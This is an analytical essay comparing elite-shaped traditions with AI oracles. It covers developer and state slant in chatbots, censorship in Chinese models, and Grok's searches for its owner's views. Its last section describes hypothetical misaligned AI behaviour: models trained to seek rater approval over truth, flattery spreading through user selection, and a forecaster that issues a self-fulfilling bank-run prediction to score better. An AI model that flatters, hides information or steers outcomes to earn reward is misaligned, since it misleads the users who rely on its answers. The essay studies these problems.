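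The priest could cheat like this by having his nephew imitate the bird in some springs. If the nephew does it in less than about 43 per cent of springs, whatever the weather, the priest can compensate by choosing a bird that gives fewer false alarms, and the villagers will still wait in 60 springs. If the nephew does it more often, there would be a call in more than 30 of the 70 mild springs, even with a bird that was never wrong. A call would then precede mild weather more often than frost, and villagers who understood this would ignore it.

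Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who must report honestly does at least as well as he would under any other arrangement for passing on information. A tradition's designer therefore has a selfish reason to limit his own cheating. So strict rules against faking omens are weak evidence that the omens serve the people who consult them, because a priest who chose the omen could welcome those rules.

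Followers can protect themselves by demanding better evidence. If the judge could commit in advance to convicting only when the evidence made guilt at least 90 per cent likely, she would convict about 33 defendants in 100, only three of them innocent, even if the prosecutor designed his inquiry to win as many convictions as possible. She could also look for evidence that he does not control. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the prosecutor's advantage depends on his control over what information comes to light, and that an unexpected witness could upset it. Similarly, a village with a second way of predicting frost would have less need of the priest's bird.

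### Rivalry between groups

Competition between groups might still remove the worst practices. A village that plants late most years should do worse than its neighbours, who may then displace it or attract its people. But some of the main supporters of cultural group selection concede quite a lot when they consider rulers who shape the rules.

Richerson and Henrich (2012), in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, accept that "predatory elites" with coercive power may establish rules that disproportionately benefit themselves. They add that ideologically motivated groups may sustain "mad extremes", at least for brief periods. They mention brief periods only for the extremists, and do not suggest that ordinary predatory elites have to be short-lived.

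Their concession also covers elites who cannot use force. Because people copy those they admire, a prestigious person could profess a belief she does not hold, knowing that it will benefit her and harm her imitators. This matters for the value of survival as evidence, because such a belief would spread by what looks like free copying, with no edict or punishment to explain it.

Cofnas notes that Richerson and Henrich do not discuss what their concession implies for models of cultural evolution. He also fairly points out that people who impose rules on others may do so out of altruism, or because they believe everyone gains if the group does well.

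Richerson and Henrich expect traditions to be sorted faster where people copy successful neighbours or move to join them, but a ruler may be able to prevent both. Conquest, which takes centuries, would then be the main process left.

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie has shown that harmful institutions can last for centuries in these conditions. Her 2007 article *"Whatever is, is right"?* criticizes historians who assume that serfdom, guilds and similar institutions must have solved some economic problem because they lasted so long. Rules affect both how much people produce and who gets it. A powerful group can gain from a rule that makes society as a whole poorer if the group's own share grows enough.

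Ogilvie's main example is guilds of merchants and craftsmen. They kept out competitors, including many women, Jews and migrants, and tried to keep prices high and wages low. Rulers enforced the guilds' privileges, and in return guilds gave them fees, loans and help in collecting taxes. She studied a company of merchants at Calw in Württemberg, in south-west Germany, that from 1650 to 1797 had the sole right to buy the worsted cloth woven in the surrounding district. The weavers had to sell to the company, but they had their own guild, which kept other people out of weaving.

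The historian S. R. Epstein disagreed with Ogilvie, arguing that craft guilds lasted because they made masters willing to train apprentices, which helped spread skills. Ogilvie replied that people also learned trades where guilds were weak or absent. Even if Epstein is right about training, that would not explain why a guild had to exclude Jews or limit what widows could do. An institution can provide a real service and also have rules that only protect its members, and people can't tell from its survival which of these kept it going.

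Rivalry eventually ended some guilds. France abolished them in the German territories it annexed west of the Rhine in the 1790s. But the guilds there were centuries old by then, and many generations of outsiders had lived under their rules. Singh and colleagues cite political scientists' finding that groups often keep inferior rules even when their leaders know of better ones, as we would expect if the people enforcing the rules act in their own interest.

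### Leaving and resisting

Followers can discipline a designer much faster if they have exit, meaning they can leave a group or stop using a source of advice without losing more than they can bear. The best-known demonstration of exit's effects is the experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in which players moved to the group that allowed punishment.

Each player could pay up to 20 tokens into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. In a group of 12, a player who paid in one token got back only about 0.13 of it, so a selfish player would pay nothing. But if everyone paid in all their tokens, each would end up with 32 instead of 20. In the group with punishment, a player could then spend one token to take three from somebody else.

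By the last round, 93 per cent of the 84 players were in the group with punishment. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other group, and earned 51.4 tokens in the round, compared with 41.9. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reported in 2023 an exact repetition with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five of the laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The results in Oxford and Warsaw pointed in the same direction, but the difference in earnings there was small enough to be due to chance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players ended up in the group with punishment.

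The finding is solid, but the players had information that few followers of a tradition get. From the second round onwards, the computer showed them the average earnings in both groups before they chose. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, Gürerk's doctoral thesis (2007), describes a version in which new players also saw the results of an earlier experiment. These players joined the group with punishment more readily and reached full cooperation sooner. Exit works better when people know how those who chose differently have fared, and a ruler who controls news from the neighbours can keep them from finding out.

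Nobody in the main experiment had designed the rules to profit from the players. Gürerk also studied teams in which a leader could choose to reward or punish the others. Most leaders began with rewards, but the majority eventually preferred punishment, and teams under punishment cooperated better in the end. Those leaders contributed to the joint project along with their teams, whereas a chief who lived on tribute would have different reasons to punish people.

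Cofnas objects that a hunter-gatherer who left the band could die. He adds that foragers who do get the chance to move usually join a band with a similar culture. Someone who wanted to escape a rule might therefore find that the next band had it too.

Suppose, for example, that a year in a fairly run village is worth 10 to a family. A year in the next village would be worth 8 to them as newcomers, but moving would take 3 off that. Their chief can therefore take up to 5 from them before they would be better off leaving. If the chief of the next village takes 4 from newcomers, a year there is worth only 4, or 1 after the move, and their own chief can take up to 9. Each chief can demand more because the other does, even if they never consult each other.

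People have better chances where they can choose among many organizations. Richerson and Henrich give clubs, firms and states with open borders as examples. Members quit, customers go elsewhere and citizens move, so unsuccessful organizations fail without anyone being killed or enslaved. This is a good argument for making it easy to leave, but it isn't evidence that traditions were sorted in a similar way in places where people couldn't leave.

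Followers who cannot leave may still resist. Richerson and Henrich expect rules that work badly to provoke more resistance and so break down more often, which would make survival somewhat better evidence that a rule works well. But they also note that people often realize how badly off they are only if they know of a group that does better. People also have to see a harm to resist it. Peasants know when a landlord takes a third of the grain, but a family slowly poisoned by badly processed manioc may not notice the harm and has nobody to rebel against.

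Early eighteenth-century ships offer a rough comparison. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Peter Leeson, who found that merchant captains could legally use force on their crews, and that the rules on merchant ships favoured captains. Neither merchant sailors nor pirates could leave in the middle of the ocean, but pirates elected their captains and could vote them out. Their written articles gave the captain only a slightly larger share of the plunder than an ordinary crew member. Pirates had also stolen their ships, so they had no owner on shore to satisfy. Still, the comparison suggests that people who can't leave may get tolerable rules if they can remove the person in charge.

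All three checks raise the probability that a surviving practice is good. In the earlier calculation, if they reduced the chance that a bad practice under ruler control survives from 0.6 to 0.3, and nothing else changed, that probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. A follower who knows that her ancestors could leave, compare and refuse has more reason to trust what they handed down than one whose ancestors were serfs.

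### When acceptance counts

A defender of a tradition might answer that its followers accept it, and that they are the best judges of their own lives. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that power produced their acceptance.

A serf may believe that God placed his lord above him because he learned it as a child from a priest whom the lord appointed, and has never heard anyone deny it in public. If the lord cites this belief as proof that he rules rightly, he is relying on a belief he helped create. The serf would have come to believe it whether or not it was true, just as a practice that rulers protect survives whether or not it is good.

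Williams suggested asking what people would think if they understood how they came to hold the belief. It is hard to decide when power has produced a belief in the relevant way, since all teaching involves some power. A schoolteacher makes children learn their multiplication tables and may punish them if they don't. But a pupil who later thinks about this has no reason to give up arithmetic, because he can check the sums for himself. The serf can't check what God intended, so once he learns who chose the priest, he has little left to support his belief.

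A practice that fails the test is not necessarily harmful. A tyrant could forbid pregnant women to eat shark and train them to be grateful for the order, and the ban would still protect their babies from poisoning. Inferring from his motives that shark is safe would be the genetic fallacy again. The women's gratitude would not justify his rule, nor would it be evidence about whether shark is safe.

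People rarely find out how they would react to the truth about their own beliefs. The women of Ilahita found out when the men confessed to the trick in the spirit house, and the men then lost much of their authority.

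## AI oracles shaped by their developers

Unlike the women of Ilahita, people who consult an AI oracle know from the start that somebody built it. They know much less about which of the developer's choices affected an answer, or what the developer hoped to gain.

### Where a developer's choices enter

Most AI oracles today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer first collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict which word comes next. The developer then has raters, users or other models score its answers, and trains it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Many developers also write principles for the model to follow and use them in this training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec.

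Developers can still change the answers after training by writing a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's question and that most companies keep secret. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe these instructions as a stack in which the company that made the model sets rules nobody further down can override, a firm that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user's wishes come last. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so whoever ranks or filters the pages has some control over what the chatbots report.

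Training a model on people's judgements can turn their slight preference into nearly uniform answers. Suppose a model describes a politician warmly half the time and coolly half the time, and raters prefer the warm description in 60 per cent of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the textbook version of the method, full training multiplies the model's odds of a warm answer by 1.5 to the power *k*, where *k* is larger if the developer lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. The model then answers warmly 60 per cent of the time if *k* is 1, 88 per cent if *k* is 5, and 98 per cent if *k* is 10. The village priests who filtered proverbs needed ten generations to reach 90 per cent. Developers usually stop before training reaches its theoretical end point, but a single run can still do much of this filtering.

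A slant at any of these points may serve the developer's interest, express its sincere values, or be unintended. The examples in this table are illustrative and do not describe particular companies.

| Where the choice enters | Interest | Sincere values | Unintended bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dropping pages that criticize the company | Dropping racist forums | Using whatever text is free, much of it from one government |
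| Feedback | Rewarding answers that keep people chatting | Rewarding refusals to help with weapons | Raters mistaking confidence for accuracy |
| Written principles | Avoiding topics that could cost a licence | Requiring honesty when the truth is unwelcome | Treating one culture's idea of politeness as everyone's |
| System prompt | Forbidding criticism of the owner | Asking for sources from every side | A line about identity that leads to searches for the owner's opinions |
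| Retrieved sources | Putting partners' pages first | Preferring official statistics | Missing good sources behind paywalls |

These causes often mix. A company may sincerely think strict AI regulation would be a mistake and also expect to lose money from it. Its staff would then be in much the same position as the abbot who recopied the books he found edifying. To tell the causes apart, an outsider can look for written instructions, changes that follow an embarrassment, and slants that appear only where the developer or its government has something to lose.

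### State media in the training data

Governments can influence a model without any help from its developer. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to follow Chinese state media from the web into commercial chatbots. They began with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models.

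About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, contained such passages, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the official wording had spread to other sites, and a developer who filtered out only official sites would have missed it.

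Companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive official phrases, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them correctly. This suggests that their training data included the phrases.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a small model from Meta that anyone can download and alter. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on other Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other texts also made answers more pro-government, but the effect was weaker. When the researchers asked in Chinese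 whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

If commercial models have absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same questions in both languages. Nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

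The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. Answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable, compared with answers in English, where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may praise their governments online for reasons other than state control. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations. Their argument depends on how well the studies fit together, and the experiment with Llama makes the proposed mechanism believable.

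Some researchers think state media's influence on AI models has so far been unintentional. Officials scripted articles to persuade newspaper readers, and developers collected them as training data because they were plentiful and free. The models can then repeat the message without the byline that would have put a reader on guard. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles found in widely used web data, where they make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text. Small languages have the least other writing to balance these articles.

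Governments now know that this works, and some may start writing text to influence AI models. People can have a reason to maintain an effect that began by accident, just as the fees for marriage dispensations gave popes a reason to keep the restrictions on marriage.

### Nineteen models and four thousand politicians

State media may explain why a model's answers differ between languages, but not why two companies' models differ in the same language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of difference in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They chose 3,991 political figures born after 1850 who had Wikipedia entries in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

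Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, but the answers vary with small changes in wording, and few people use a chatbot that way. Buyl and colleagues asked each of 19 models to tell them about a person, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also gave the figures tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

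One dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 55 per cent of the variation between combinations of model and language. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell mainly at the progressive end. Answers also varied with the model's home region. American models' answers in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models' answers in Chinese. The figures favoured by the Chinese models were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

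Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with equality and the environment more favourably, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did the same for those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Alibaba's model favoured the United States and Europe, and Baidu's favoured China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba is aiming at international markets and Baidu at the Chinese one. If they are right, the difference comes more from commercial interest than from conviction. The makers of Teuken, a German model, were more explicit about values and set out to reflect European ones. In French and Spanish, Teuken stood out at the progressive end of the range.

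The title somewhat overstates what the results can support. Buyl and colleagues did not try to find what caused the differences between models, because most companies reveal too little about how they build them. They also had no independent measure of what the creators believe. Co-author Tijl De Bie says the models match common perceptions of the companies (Dolan 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, which covers the version later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*). But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out close to Grok, and Meta's close to Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations. Some of the differences may be accidents of data or method.

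A smaller problem is that each model rated its own description, so some of the difference may lie in how the models rate rather than in what they write. Western politicians are also over-represented, and the companies have since replaced the models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The study is good evidence that a user who picks a model also picks a political slant, but it only weakly supports the idea that anyone planned the slant.

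### Censorship as the price of a licence

The evidence of intent is much stronger in China, because the state has put its requirements in writing. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required models to uphold "core socialist values" and have forbidden content that harms the nation's image or incites people to overturn the socialist system. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

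In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

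Chinese models might differ for innocent reasons, such as the text they learned from or what their customers want. Pan and Xu tested this by comparing the models' answers in Chinese and English. If the Chinese-language web were the main cause, every model should do much worse in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused these far less often, as one would expect if their makers had restricted particular subjects on purpose.

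The timing also suggests that regulation played a part. ChatGLM, which refused least often, was the only Chinese model in the study whose version predated the rules. But it also came out of a university, which might explain its openness, and Pan and Xu stress that they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals. Some evidence of regulation's effect comes from the regulator itself, which announced in 2025 that a campaign had led BaiChuan's company to stop using questionable data sources and other companies to get better at blocking sensitive political content.

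*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but found answers that left out points the model had raised in its visible reasoning. Such omissions are harder for users to notice than a refusal. The gaps were largest for questions that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act together. The low refusal rate seems to conflict with Pan and Xu's 36 per cent, though the two teams asked different questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in several languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its output. This suggests that the restrictions came from choices made in training, since a filter on the company's website would not be part of the model itself.

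The state is the main interested designer here. Companies do the designing and enforcing on its behalf, for reasons that may have little to do with belief, much as lineages on the south China coast built approved temples to stay on good terms with officials. Western companies' models also leave out political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia and found refusals or selective omissions about political figures in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

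Pan and Xu point out that the harm falls mainly on people who know little about a subject. A reader who has heard of Liu Xiaobo will see that the answer is nonsense, but someone reading his name for the first time has no reason to doubt it.

### Grok and its owner

Musk has said more about what he wants from a model than most owners of AI companies have. He has tried to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy, according to *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star. But the best-known case of Grok following his views may have been an accident.

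In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and asked for a one-word answer. Willison writes in *Grok* (2025) that the model's visible reasoning showed it searching the social network X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and American immigration.

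Willison got Grok to display its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both positions. In a test by another user, Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so a request for its own opinion led it to search for his. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It also added an instruction to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

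The company may be right that it never asked for this behaviour. An owner can still benefit from a bias that nobody intended, and he has less reason than his critics to look for it. Users found this one within days because Grok displayed its searches. If the bias had come from training alone, with no search to reveal it, users could have seen only that some answers agreed with Musk.

In another episode in 2025, somebody did alter the instructions, and Grok began bringing up a debunked claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, and later published its prompts and introduced round-the-clock monitoring. The word "unauthorized" means that the company had not approved the change, but leaves open who made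 it and why. Users noticed the change because it was so clumsy, and it might have lasted much longer if it had affected only questions about South Africa.

Grok later ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'*. This is poor evidence that its developers planned the apparent flattery, because some users had set out to provoke such answers. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting".

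### A government chatbot changes its answers

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses technology from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions with information from official sources. When asked who won the 2020 presidential election, it answered Joe Biden and cited the National Archives. TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that it began declining the question while Trump, who maintains that he won, was still speaking at the launch. It also stopped answering questions about whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next day Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers and others got refusals.

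The timing and the choice of topics suggest that someone intervened to spare the president embarrassment. But a team running a portal for public services might sincerely want to keep it out of politics, and chatbots' answers vary from one conversation to the next. NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, an Agence France-Presse report, says it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. A White House official said only that the site would continue to be updated. Any intervention was narrow, since the chatbot kept contradicting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, and nobody seems to have made it repeat his version of the election.

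The case also shows that several parties can shape one answer. Google and xAI trained the models, officials chose the sources and presumably wrote instructions, and the National Archives supplied the fact.

### Developers and elites compared

| | Priests, chiefs and other elites | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Often unknown; elites more often chose or enforced practices than invented them | A named company, though regulators, other firms and writers on the web also contribute |
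| Evidence of intent | Rare, and often from enemies or court records | Published principles, some published prompts, owners' statements and regulations |
| Speed of change | Months at the fastest, usually generations | Hours for a prompt, months for a new model |
| People under one design | A village, sometimes an empire | Up to hundreds of millions, in many countries |
| Rivals | Neighbouring groups, other gods, household worship | Several companies, which learn from much of the same text |
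| Exit | Often costly, sometimes fatal | Usually cheap, unless a state blocks rivals or a service has only one gateway |
| Tests by outsiders | Few and hard to repeat | Cheap and repeatable, mainly where the tester knows the answer |

Scale can make a developer more dangerous than a priesthood, even if its intentions are no worse. Suppose 100 villages each have their own priest, and each priest has a 10 per cent chance of imposing a harmful rule. On average, ten villages suffer, and their people can see that the other ninety are doing better. If one developer makes the rule for all 100 villages, with the same chance of harm, the average harm is the same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that every village suffers at once. In that case, people have no unharmed village to copy or move to, and competition between villages cannot remove the rule.

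xAI corrected Grok within days, whereas the medieval Church took generations to narrow its marriage rules. Faster change lets developers fix mistakes sooner, but a tradition that changes slowly gives people time to notice its effects. The harm from badly processed manioc can take decades to appear, and users may go through many versions of a model before a comparable harm appears.

A developer can also tailor its AI's answers to each user, which a priest could not do with a public omen. Suppose a company earns a commission on a product that suits 30 people in 100. Half of its users are trusting and buy if its recommendations are right at least half the time. The other half are cautious and buy only if the recommendations are right at least nine times in ten. If the company must use the same policy for everyone, it sells the most with a strict one, recommending the product to the 30 people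 it suits and about three others. It then makes about 33 sales per 100 users, and the product suits nearly everyone who buys it.

If the company can tell the two groups apart, it keeps the strict policy for cautious users and recommends the product to 60 in 100 trusting users, although it suits only 30 of those 60. Sales rise to about 47 per 100 users. Under the shared policy, the cautious users had unknowingly protected the trusting ones. The studies described above found that answers vary with the language of the question, but none tested whether a company tailors its answers to individuals for profit.

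In other respects users of a model are better off than followers of a priest. A test like Pan and Xu's can produce 14,500 answers from one model in one language, and other researchers can repeat it. Testing the Zande poison oracle as thoroughly would have required thousands of chickens. But such tests have limits. Pan and Xu questioned the models through a programming interface, so the version in an ordinary user's app may behave differently, and a developer can change a model the day after a test. Researchers could also judge answers about Liu Xiaobo because they already knew who he was. When nobody can check a model's advice, researchers can measure whether its answers vary suspiciously, but not whether they are right.

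Publishing principles and prompts is also a gain, since Roman augurs did not announce which rules they had adjusted for political convenience. But a published prompt mostly shows what its developers wanted, and is weak evidence of what the model does. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about whether they make models safer, fairer or more obedient. They warn that a government that regulates the wording may get only a "false sense of control".

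Competition also helps, because users who dislike one chatbot can quickly switch to another. De Bie would rather have governments prevent AI monopolies than enforce neutrality, which he thinks nobody can define. But competition is a weaker check when rival models share a source of error. When Waight and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, they found a slant towards the Chinese government in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A user who compared the two companies' answers would have found that they agreed, and might have trusted both more. In China, the government began blocking ChatGPT in early 2023, so users there can mostly only switch to another registered model. Even in the United States, switching may become harder for some purposes, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to connect their public services to America.gov.

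### Old power or a new kind

There is a good case that AI oracles are an old situation in a new form. Most of the evidence would be familiar to historians of Tianhou or the colonial courts. Several parties shape the result, some from interest and others from conviction or habit, and the people in charge often benefit from things they did not plan. Much of the slant in the models comes from newspapers and official phrases that people were already reading. On this view, users need other sources to consult and a way to compare results, as followers of traditions always have. They probably have more of both than a Kachin villager had.

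The argument that AI oracles differ in kind from earlier elite-shaped traditions starts from how few people can hold all the power. Most elites in the historical record worked on practices they had inherited, and they needed other people's cooperation. Even Akhenaten, who had more control than most, could not change what people worshipped at home. A developer routinely creates, chooses and enforces a product that no earlier generation has lived with, and can measure how users respond before deciding what to change next.

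The first reading fits developers' motives better, because a mixture of greed, sincerity and carelessness is nothing new. The second fits the technology better, because one company can now reach people on every continent in the same week. The second reading is strongest where a state licenses every model or one system controls access to a service, and weakest where people can choose between developers that really differ.

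Models that anyone can download and alter are most like household worship, because their users do not depend on a company's website or its latest prompt. Researchers changed Llama's political leanings by training it on a few thousand articles, and a community could presumably do the same for its own purposes. Most people lack the skill, though, and a downloaded model keeps what its developer trained into it. Models derived from DeepSeek, for example, still have its restrictions.

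## AI oracles with goals of their own

A developer could publish every instruction, intend no harm and still sell an oracle whose answers favour an outcome nobody chose. Here, an AI system has a goal if it tends to bring about a certain outcome in many situations and changes its behaviour when something gets in the way. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because it looks for a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one. This doesn't imply that the program is conscious or cares about winning.

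### How training can produce an unintended goal

Developers don't usually write goals into a language model directly. Training rewards its answers, and different goals can produce the same answers.

Suppose a developer wants true answers and pays experts to mark them, and the experts are right about 95 questions in 100. A model that always gave the true answer would get 95 marks, while one that always gave the answer the experts believed would get 100. Training would therefore favour the model that aims at approval, even though the developer wanted the truth and the experts marked honestly. The two models agree on 95 test questions in 100, so they would be hard to tell apart before release. They might disagree far more often afterwards, when users ask about things the experts don't understand.

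A real model may not learn anything as simple as either aim. It could instead learn many habits that happen to score well, and then it might behave unpredictably on new questions without pursuing any goal.

### Practices that are good at spreading

The nearest parallel in culture comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture that people copy. He argued that a meme's features can help it spread whether or not it does its carriers any good. His examples include the threat of hellfire, which frightens people into keeping the faith and teaching it. Dawkins remarked that a scheming priesthood might almost have planned this, but he doubted that the priests were clever enough.

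The simplest case is a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't send out five copies. If one reader in four obeys, each letter produces 1.25 new ones on average, and the number grows. If only one reader in ten would copy the letter without the threat, each would produce half a letter on average, and the chain would die out. The threat survives because it gets the letter copied, and it needn't benefit the readers or whoever wrote it.

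The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea in *Breaking the Spell* (2006). He begins with an ant that keeps climbing blades of grass because a parasite in its brain must reach the stomach of a sheep or cow, and he asks whether ideas could use people in a similar way. He thinks that folk religions began as "wild" practices that nobody managed. Later, stewards such as priests and theologians began to look after the doctrine and revise it, much as shepherds came to look after wild sheep. Some stewards profited, but many gave up a great deal for their religion.

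Critics such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber object that people mostly rebuild ideas from hints instead of copying them exactly, so memes resemble genes less than Dawkins suggested. But Dawkins's basic point still holds, because a tradition can persist without benefiting either its followers or an elite.

Memes and AI oracles can both acquire a tendency that nobody intended, memes through copying and oracles through scoring. The doctrine of hell can't plan or foresee anything, so it improves only after people have tried many versions and forgotten most of them, although a preacher can try another argument when one fails to impress a sceptic. An AI system that can predict how people will react could discard a bad message before sending it and choose a different one for each listener.

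An AI could also spread without any planning, the way a chain letter does. If users stay with the models that flatter them, and companies build new models to resemble the popular ones, flattery will become more common even if no company wants it.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

An oracle can have a dangerous aim even if its developer asks only for accuracy. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it. Two very different forecasts could each be accurate once published. A forecast of 98 per cent would lead so many people to withdraw their money that the chance of a run really would be 98 per cent, while a forecast of 10 per cent would leave most people calm and the chance at 10 per cent.

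Developers often score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes get large negative scores.

| Forecast of a run | Score if there is a run | Score if there isn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.02 | −3.91 | −0.10 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

The average for the 98 per cent forecast is 0.98 × (−0.02) + 0.02 × (−3.91), or about −0.10. An oracle that picks whichever forecast scores best will announce 98 per cent and cause the run, even if it has no political interest in the outcome. That forecast scores better only because the outcome is easier to predict after it than after the reassuring one. If the reassuring forecast were 1 per cent instead of 10, its average score would be about −0.06, and the same oracle would announce it and keep the bank open.

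Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse this problem in general. The scoring rules they study reward honesty as long as forecasts can't affect events. When forecasts can, these rules favour extreme self-fulfilling forecasts over moderate ones, and usually reward some dishonesty. In their example of a bank run, the self-fulfilling forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. But under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 97 per cent, which makes the actual chance of a run about 94 per cent. The oracle would exaggerate the danger a little because doing so makes a run more likely.

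A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, but the rule still gives some self-fulfilling forecasts higher scores than others. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no such rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is close to honest.

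Whether a real oracle would cause the run depends on how it learns and chooses its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods in which the forecaster adjusts to the likely outcome without considering its own power to change that outcome. In their bank example, a forecaster could make a guess, work out the chance of a run that guess would produce, and use that as its next guess. It would drift down to 10 per cent if it started at 50, and up to 90 if it started at 70. It could still cause a run, but only because of where it started, much as a tradition can depend on an accident in its early history. A model trained on old records also gets no reward for influence, since its forecasts can't change the recorded outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) attributes the danger to systems that search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, whether their developers built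 in the search or it emerged in training.

The same paper proposes making several AI forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what another loses. Making the future easier to predict for all of them then gives none of them an advantage. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests letting the oracle answer with a set of values instead of a single number. Readers who saw that several forecasts could come true would at least know that the outcome depended partly on them.

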